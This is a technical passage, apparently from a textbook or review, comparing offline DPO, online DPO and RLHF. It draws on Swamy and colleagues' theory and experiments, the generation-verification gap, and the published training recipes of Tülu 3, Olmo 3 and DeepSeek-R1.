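Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model because it adds up scores for individual tokens. An ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a finished answer, is a global one in their terms. Direct likelihood training chooses the policy whose local reward makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. This is DPO with β at 1 and no reference model. RLHF instead fits a global reward model r to the same choices, and then finds the policy that maximises

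E[r(x, y)] + H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty to keep the algebra simple.

The theorem assumes that global and local reward models can represent the same functions, and that training finds the best one. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so they reach the same fit. If direct training finds the policy π̂, the global reward model's score r for answer y to prompt x is log π̂(y|x). The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy is proportional to e^r, which here equals π̂(y|x) and already sums to 1, so RLHF also returns π̂.

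For example, suppose answers A and B are the only possible replies to the panicking user, and labellers choose B 73% of the time. Direct training produces a policy that writes B with probability 0.73 and A with probability 0.27. The matching reward scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31, and the second stage of RLHF turns them back into the same probabilities.

A second theorem gives the same result for DPO and RLHF with a reference model. It also requires the policy to be flexible enough to represent the best solutions among all possible policies.

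These theorems hold for any set of comparisons, however small or unrepresentative, whereas most theory on RLHF and DPO depends on how much data there is or how well it covers the possible answers. But the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026 states them in terms of sets of solutions. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, they therefore don't determine which solution a real training run will find.

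### The same comparisons and the same loss

To find where the theory fails, the researchers trained Pythia models on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They used the DPO loss throughout. For offline DPO, they trained the policy on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, they first trained a global reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward scores formed a new preference pair.

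GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written summaries. The table gives the win rates reported in the ICLR submission, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
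| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. With 600 posts, a single win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper also reports a gap of 10 to 12 points, from a separate experiment that varied the amount of preference data. The ICLR submission omits that experiment.

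The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap. Offline and online DPO took the same number of steps from the SFT model, and a second pass over the human pairs helped the smaller model much less than a round of online DPO did.

Swamy and colleagues also checked whether online training was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. They scored the policies on the objective that both methods are supposed to share, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with a KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved on the offline policy by this measure too. Offline DPO had not found the best policy for that objective, so the assumption of exact training failed. The ICLR submission argues that training was equally imperfect for both methods, so this imperfection is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two methods learned from different pairs, and one pass over the human pairs may have left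 offline DPO further from its best solution.

Unlike most tests of online training, the experiment sampled all the answers once, before training, instead of sampling continuously from the changing policy. This saved computation. "Online DPO, starting from SFT" therefore means training on a fixed set of the SFT model's own answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same arrangement and called it offline DPO.

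The 6-point gap combines the effects of the reward model, the use of the SFT model's own summaries and the selection of extreme pairs. The human pairs contain summaries from a variety of models, while the new pairs contain the SFT model's own summaries. Choosing the best and worst of 25 probably also gives a clearer contrast than most human pairs do. The gap doesn't include any effect of a policy gradient, because the team never used one. The paper's subtitle refers to the value of reinforcement learning, but the experiments involve it only in the broad sense of learning from scored answers.

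### Five other explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations for the gap before proposing their own. Their evidence is much stronger against some of the five than against others.

One explanation is that a policy learns more from its own answers, as Tang and colleagues concluded. The researchers address this explanation with the information argument instead of an experiment.

Another explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. The researchers accept that this contributes but doubt it is the whole cause. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap, and SimPO did well on several benchmarks without a reference model. In the researchers' own experiment, offline and online DPO also used the same form of regularisation.

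New answers from online training might also make a good policy easier to find without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku puzzle easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the solution. The team tested this by generating and labelling answers for the SFT prompts as well, which nearly tripled the training set. Win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is good evidence that the original number of prompts was enough, but weaker evidence that new answers don't make training easier, because the first 93,000 pairs might already have provided most of that benefit.

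Reward models might also be better than policies at learning from varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human pairs with a narrower set, in which the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs had a win rate of 56.8%. Online DPO reached 58.8% when it started from the SFT model and 65.2% when it started from the offline DPO model.

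Swamy and colleagues emphasise that a reward model trained on narrow data still improved the offline policy by 8.4 points. But online DPO's advantage when it started from the SFT model shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. They consider this unsurprising because both methods now learned from the SFT model's own summaries, and only the labels and the choice of pairs differed. This suggests much of the original gap came from whose answers were in the pairs. The reward model made a large difference only when it scored new answers from an improved policy, as one would also expect if fresh samples matter.

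The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to new answers, and the researchers' results support it. They compared three kinds of reward model by the likelihood each assigned to human choices left out of its training data, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
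| Local, without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The order was the same when the researchers used the reward models for best-of-n. With 25 summaries to choose from, the global reward model's picks were the best and those of DPO's implicit reward were the worst. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it leaves open why models that start from the same network and learn from the same pairs generalise differently.

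The researchers' explanation is that a local reward model has to learn something more complicated. The table gives this limited support. Removing the reference model accounts for about 60% of the difference between DPO and the global reward model at the smaller size and about 80% at the larger one, although the researchers changed β at the same time. Only the remainder can come from scoring token by token. The global reward models were also trained with a learning rate ten times as high as the other two kinds and a batch half as large. The researchers had chosen the lower rate because it made DPO policies perform better, and it may not have been the best rate for learning to rank.

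### The generation-verification gap

Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes a few minutes, while filling one in can take hours. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to verify but hard to generate. Swamy and colleagues propose that preference training often has this generation-verification gap, with the reward model as the verifier and the policy as the generator.

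They illustrate this with a maze. To judge routes, a model only has to learn that a route which reaches the exit without crossing a wall is better than one that doesn't, but to walk the maze it has to learn which way to turn at every point. Similarly, labellers might prefer replies to the panicking user that acknowledge the stress and suggest one practical step. A reward model can check whether a finished reply does both, while a policy has to choose each word so that the whole reply will.

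Earlier arguments of this kind assumed that the reward model was smaller than the policy and so could represent fewer functions. That can't be the reason here, because the two networks were the same size. The researchers instead rely on the common observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. There are several theories of why this happens, and the argument doesn't depend on which is correct.

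If the true reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF is likely to find a simple reward model. The second stage then searches for the best policy under that reward model. The policy may be complicated, but it has to be optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO has no such restriction, so it may arrive at a policy that fits the comparisons equally well for the wrong reasons, such as one that has only learned to avoid particular words in the rejected replies.

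A third theorem makes this precise. Let R_sim be a set of simple reward functions, and Π(R_sim) the set of policies optimal for at least one of them. If the policy network can represent every policy in Π(R_sim), then RLHF with a reward model from R_sim gives the same result as direct likelihood training restricted to Π(R_sim). A developer who could impose that restriction another way would not need a reward model, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do it.

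This also explains how the first theorem can be true and still be a poor guide to practice. Every reward function has a matching optimal policy, but computing the policy from the reward function is much harder than the reverse. A policy's token scores already contain the value of each possible next token, which Shi and colleagues call q. Converting those values to probabilities is easy, but calculating them from a reward function requires considering all the ways an answer could continue. DPO has to learn them directly from the comparisons.

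Shi and colleagues' proof about sparse rewards and their GPT-2 experiment both support the general idea.

To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among up to 25 summaries. The largest reward model chose no better than the smallest, whether the summaries came from a 1.4- or a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. But a larger policy wrote better summaries. This is what one would expect if a small network is enough for judging but not for writing.

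This result has other possible explanations. The human labels are noisy, which may limit reward models of every size. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the 25 summaries similar, so choosing among them with a better reward model helps less. The finding may also be specific to summarisation. Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model considerably improved best-of-16 results on more varied tasks, although little of that improvement carried over to PPO training.

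### Tasks where the advantage should disappear

If the explanation is correct, online DPO should have little advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. A summary that short needs little planning, so learning to write one should be about as hard as learning to judge one. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The SFT model had a win rate of 6.3%. Offline DPO raised it to 21.9%, and further training with online DPO raised it to 23.2%.

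That last gain is 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the same step with full-length summaries. Win rates are harder to compare when they are far from 50%, but the gain is also smaller on the Bradley–Terry scale, at 0.07 compared with 0.39.

The second test made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. The reward model never saw the reference summaries, so to predict the score accurately it would in effect have to know what each one contained. A model that knew this could write the reference summary itself. Offline DPO scored 0.354. The score was 0.352 after a further round of online DPO and 0.358 after a second pass of offline DPO.

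Both results match what Swamy and colleagues predicted from their hypothesis, so they support it. But other explanations could also account for them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover them better, and a policy is less likely to drift towards answers that the data doesn't represent. If coverage or fresh samples caused the original gap, it should therefore also shrink with two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have failed to help simply because it was inaccurate.

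A third prediction is that the advantage should disappear with enough preference data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy without a reward model. In the 2025 version, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the team added data. The team suggests that even the full dataset was far too small for the gap to close, which may be true but leaves the prediction unconfirmed. Swamy and colleagues claim in their 2026 abstract that online training needs less data than offline training, but the experiments in the ICLR submission don't vary the number of human comparisons.

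The hypothesis also implies that online training should help more on tasks that require longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations or agent tasks. The researchers leave this for others to test. Results from web-search agents are mixed so far, and none of those experiments compared online and offline training on the same preference data.

### Can a policy learn to judge without learning to write?

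Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that DPO's implicit reward usually ranks unseen answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model does, but they dispute that this happens because DPO also has to learn to write good answers.

The researchers argue that the implicit reward depends only on how much training has changed an answer's probability, and an answer can become many times more likely while remaining extremely rare. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.3, that factor is about 20. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly and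 still write a correct one only about once in 50 million attempts.

Researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs of one correct and one incorrect route, once as an ordinary reward model and once with the implicit reward. On new networks, the ordinary reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. But the model trained with the implicit reward produced no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

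So a generation-verification gap does not by itself make the implicit reward a worse judge. Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation for why it is usually worse. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward depends more on the specific tokens. If training raises the implicit reward of "do one quick run-through", the implicit reward of "practise it once from start to finish" may stay the same or fall.

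To test this, the team trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on the original kind of answers and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. The implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both. The advantage of a separate reward model therefore depends on how the new answers differ from the original ones.

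This explanation is more specific than a general preference for simple functions, and it fits RLHF well. During training, a policy often produces new wordings of the kinds of answers that labellers have already compared, and a reward model that responds to meaning can still score them.

In the Hamiltonian experiment, Razin's team measured how well reward models rank answers but did not train policies against them, so the results don't refute the claim that a separate reward model leads to better writing. They even show that a policy trained on fixed pairs can be much better at judging answers than at writing them. Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap in summarisation and dialogue, where the policies that ranked answers best did not write the best ones.

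Online training would also have trouble with Hamiltonian cycles, because a reward model can reward a correct route only after the policy has generated one, and this policy never did. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that online preference training can use only what the model produces.

### The disagreement over fresh samples

Swamy and colleagues use the information argument to question whether fresh samples have value in themselves. But Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment is a counterexample to any strong form of that argument, because the same information usually gave worse results in random order. The generation-verification gap can't explain the difference either, because the labels were the same.

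The two accounts are compatible if they describe different steps. Learning a simple reward gives training a better target, and fresh samples help the policy reach it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* suggests that fresh samples could help by exposing mistakes in how the current policy ranks answers, since these mistakes are harder to see in a fixed set of comparisons. The experiment with GPT-4o's labels fits this combined account, because the reward model helped much more when it labelled new answers from a policy that had already improved.

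One way to separate the two effects would be to keep sampling new answers from the policy but label them with DPO's implicit reward instead of the global reward model. If online training then worked nearly as well, the fresh samples would explain most of the gain, whereas a large drop would point to the separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues came close to this test in their best-of-n experiments. Using the implicit reward to choose among a DPO policy's samples could improve its results, though using the global reward model worked better. They did not train a policy on the samples chosen with the implicit reward.

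## What published training recipes use, and reinforcement learning without preference data

Researchers usually test DPO and online reinforcement learning as alternatives, but developers of open models have often used both, one after the other, and some have published the model's scores after each stage.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta used human preferences but no policy gradient in training Llama 3, which it released in 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). People compared answers from recent versions of the model, and the team fitted a reward model to their choices. The team then sampled typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on these picks. Finally, it applied DPO to the newest comparisons. The team ran this whole cycle six times.

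Meta's training resembles Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO more than DPO on a fixed dataset, because each round added comparisons of newer models' answers. Meta's team also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less computation and did better, especially at following instructions, but they give no figures for the comparison.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT used about 939,000 prompts. DPO used about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. To make a pair, they collected answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate each one for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

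The last stage used PPO with checkable rewards on about 30,000 prompts, a method the team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Half the prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were requests with conditions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned 0.

| Tülu 3 model | SFT | After DPO | After PPO on checkable rewards |
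|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

These are averages over 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. DPO accounts for most of the improvement at every size. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its biggest effect was on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. PPO then raised the win rate by one more percentage point.

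PPO had a narrower purpose, and the average score doesn't fully reflect its gains. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The MATH gain is probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the final version of this model partly by its MATH score. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO, then to 85.5 after PPO.

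The table doesn't show which algorithm is better, because the two used different data. DPO used ratings of answers to all kinds of requests, while PPO used only whether each answer was correct. When Lambert and colleagues trained models with each algorithm on the same preference data, the models scored about the same.

The PPO stage also used preference data. The team initialised PPO's value model from a reward model trained on preference pairs, which led to better GSM8K and average scores than initialising it from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's scores to the checkable reward made the results noisier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent gains from the last stage in a later set of models trained in the same three stages. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the team replaced PPO with GRPO and so no longer needed a reward model at that stage.

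### Olmo 3 with and without each stage

Scores after each stage do not show whether reinforcement learning would have worked as well without DPO before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Their preference pairs took the preferred answer to each prompt from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, with no judge involved. This followed a principle that Geng and colleagues had proposed. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation. Most of the rewards were checkable, but about a fifth of the prompts were conversational, and for these a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1.

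| Average over ten benchmarks | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. That is slightly less than the sum of 4.4, so the model mostly learned different things from each stage. DPO's 0.8-point lead over reinforcement learning is uncertain because the experiment used one training run per version. The team's repeated evaluations imply noise of only about 0.2 points in each average if errors on the ten benchmarks are independent, but this estimate leaves out differences between training runs.

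DPO on the preference pairs raised an earlier version's average from 70.3 to 72.9, while further SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 64.5, so the benefit of DPO did not come from imitating a better model. Geng and colleagues had found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

All ten benchmarks in this experiment test correctness automatically, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended conversation. The team also reports the finished models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. The next table compares those scores with scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. "Think" models reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models answer directly.

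| Model | Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Think 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5, then 78.1 |
| Think 32B | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2, then 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
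| Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Instruct 32B | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The two figures for Think 32B are from 750 and 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning. The longer run added 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and returned the AlpacaEval 2 score to its level before DPO. Reinforcement learning raised Instruct 32B's mathematics score by 34.6 points and lowered its conversation score by 9.9. DPO improved both scores for all four models.

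This pattern is what we would expect if each stage mainly improves what its data rewards, though a lower AlpacaEval 2 score does not prove that people would like the answers less. Ettinger and colleagues also found that AlpacaEval 2 scores fell when they used reinforcement learning only on instructions with checkable conditions. Mixing in other prompts, including conversations scored by a model, prevented the drop in that experiment.

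### Cost and convenience

Developers choose a method for reasons besides effectiveness, such as how much computation it needs. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO took 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the final PPO run took 65 hours on the same number. PPO therefore used 6.5 times as much computation as DPO but raised the average score only about a tenth as much. A developer with a limited budget could sensibly skip PPO even if it were the better algorithm.

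Most of that compute goes to generating answers. In one of the main Olmo 3 runs, a typical reinforcement learning step took about 1,000 seconds. Generating answers took the whole step, while the model update, which ran in parallel, took 125 seconds. Online DPO would also have to generate answers, so the compute DPO saves in these recipes comes from training on fixed answers, not from its loss function.

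Experiments that need less compute also get more tuning. Early in their project, Lambert and colleagues compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from a model that scored 55.7. They tried PPO with two settings, which scored 54.5 and 55.5, and a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length with six settings, which scored between 46.8 and 57.3. The best run made one pass through the data, and an otherwise identical run that made three passes scored 53.4. If the team had tried only two settings of this DPO version, it might have ranked the algorithms differently.

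Some choices in these recipes were made for legal or practical reasons. The Tülu 3 team left out HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, because some of its prompts came from conversations of doubtful legal status. The Olmo 3 team used answers from a large and a small model, partly because too few openly available models wrote out their reasoning to give a judge a varied pool of answers to compare. The team also reused the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning data for the 32-billion-parameter model to save time and computation, and ended the longer run while scores were still rising.

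A published recipe is good evidence that its combination of stages works, but weak evidence that each stage is necessary. Measuring what a stage adds requires comparing models trained with and without it, as the Olmo 3 team did. Even that comparison does not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its data, because the team did not run DPO on the reinforcement learning prompts or GRPO on the preference pairs.

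Closed laboratories publish even less. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data. A company may say it uses RLHF, but outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed without the data, the training settings and the results of leaving a stage out. They can't infer it from the finished model's performance either, because that also depends on pretraining, label quality and the amount of computation.

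### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The opposite experiment keeps the reinforcement learning and removes the preference data. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied GRPO without SFT or preference pairs. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests, and on whether the model marked off its reasoning in the required format.

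Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature*. During training, the model wrote longer solutions and went back to check its work more often, although nobody had shown it examples of this and no labeller had described it. Reinforcement learning produced these changes using a checker that had only the right answers, so preference data could not have been responsible.

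The model was worse at conversation. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in four stages from the same pretrained model, and reported scores after each one.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1: SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
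| R1, stage 2: reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable rewards | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3: SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, stage 4: reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was nearly as good at mathematics as the finished model, but its win rate on open-ended answers was less than a third as high. The last training stage added 1.7 points in mathematics and 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2. In that stage, DeepSeek added general requests and reward models trained on preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training risked exploiting the reward models' errors. Another model had labelled the pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model, so those preferences did not come directly from people.

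The difference follows from what the rewards measure. No automatic test exists for a good reply to the panicking user, so reinforcement learning on checkable rewards could improve that reply only as a side effect, such as by making the model more careful. R1-Zero is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can be valuable by itself where correctness can be checked. R1's last stage is more relevant to conversation, and it combined reinforcement learning with preference data. DeepSeek did not try online or offline DPO in place of reinforcement learning, so the 25.5 points do not measure the policy gradient's contribution.

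Even in mathematics, a large gain does not always mean the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the model making more use of a problem-solving method it already had. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

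One suspected cause is that some models saw the test problems or similar ones before reinforcement learning began. Outsiders cannot check this when a company keeps its pretraining data secret. Partly to make such checks possible, Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, along with its pretraining data. They also removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data.

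### New abilities or more reliable ones

Random rewards raise the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it solve familiar ones more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

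1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost always solve each problem at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first. Reinforcement learning has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

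Yue and colleagues tested several families of models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, extended the range of problems it could solve.

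On this account, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does something like what PPO did in OpenAI's early experiments, where it trained the policy to produce in one try the kind of answer that best-of-n sampling would select. That is still useful, since a user normally gets one answer and has no checker to pick the best of 256.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts at an AIME problem can sometimes reach the right answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a model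 trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even with very many attempts. The result depends on how well the checking model recognises bad reasoning.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, pass@128 stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

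These results suggest that the answer depends on the task and on how long training lasts. Online training can use only what the model produces, so progress on a very hard problem has to come from easier problems that share some of its steps. Training on a wide range of problems makes such overlap more likely.

In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that their DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model on AIME for every k up to 32, the largest they tried. They conclude that DPO extended what the model could do. But Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so 32 may be too few to tell. DPO could still plausibly have added new abilities, because it used answers from a stronger model, and the Olmo model would not have produced all of them itself.

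### Whether on-policy training forgets less

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning damages them less than SFT does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a separate model on a robot's pick-and-place task. For each task, they ran SFT and GRPO with many settings and compared models that reached the same accuracy on that task. For the language model, they measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

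At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the old skills, even without a KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language model.

They explain this by pointing out that many different policies can solve the same task. SFT moves the model towards the solutions in its examples, even if they are very unlike the model's own. Online training samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more common, so the model tends to reach a solution close to where it started.

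The researchers also tested whether learning from incorrect answers could explain the difference. They compared GRPO with a simple on-policy method that learns only from correct answers, and SFT with SimPO, a DPO-type method that learned from fixed correct and incorrect answers. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting, and the two offline methods gave similar results to each other, so the difference came from on-policy sampling rather than from learning from incorrect answers. This differs from results on performance, where RLOO beat RAFT largely because it also learned from worse answers.

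Reinforcement learning was not essential to reducing forgetting. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. With such examples for a language model, a developer could preserve its skills without online training. Nobody has a practical way to calculate them, but sampling from the model approximates them.

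The comparison was between SFT and reinforcement learning that rewarded task success, so it is only indirect evidence about training on preferences. On-policy training also doesn't prevent forgetting if it goes on long enough. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores usually fell as PPO moved the model further from its starting point, which fits the link with KL divergence. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model lost all its AlpacaEval 2 gains from DPO in a run that sampled every answer from a recent version of the model.
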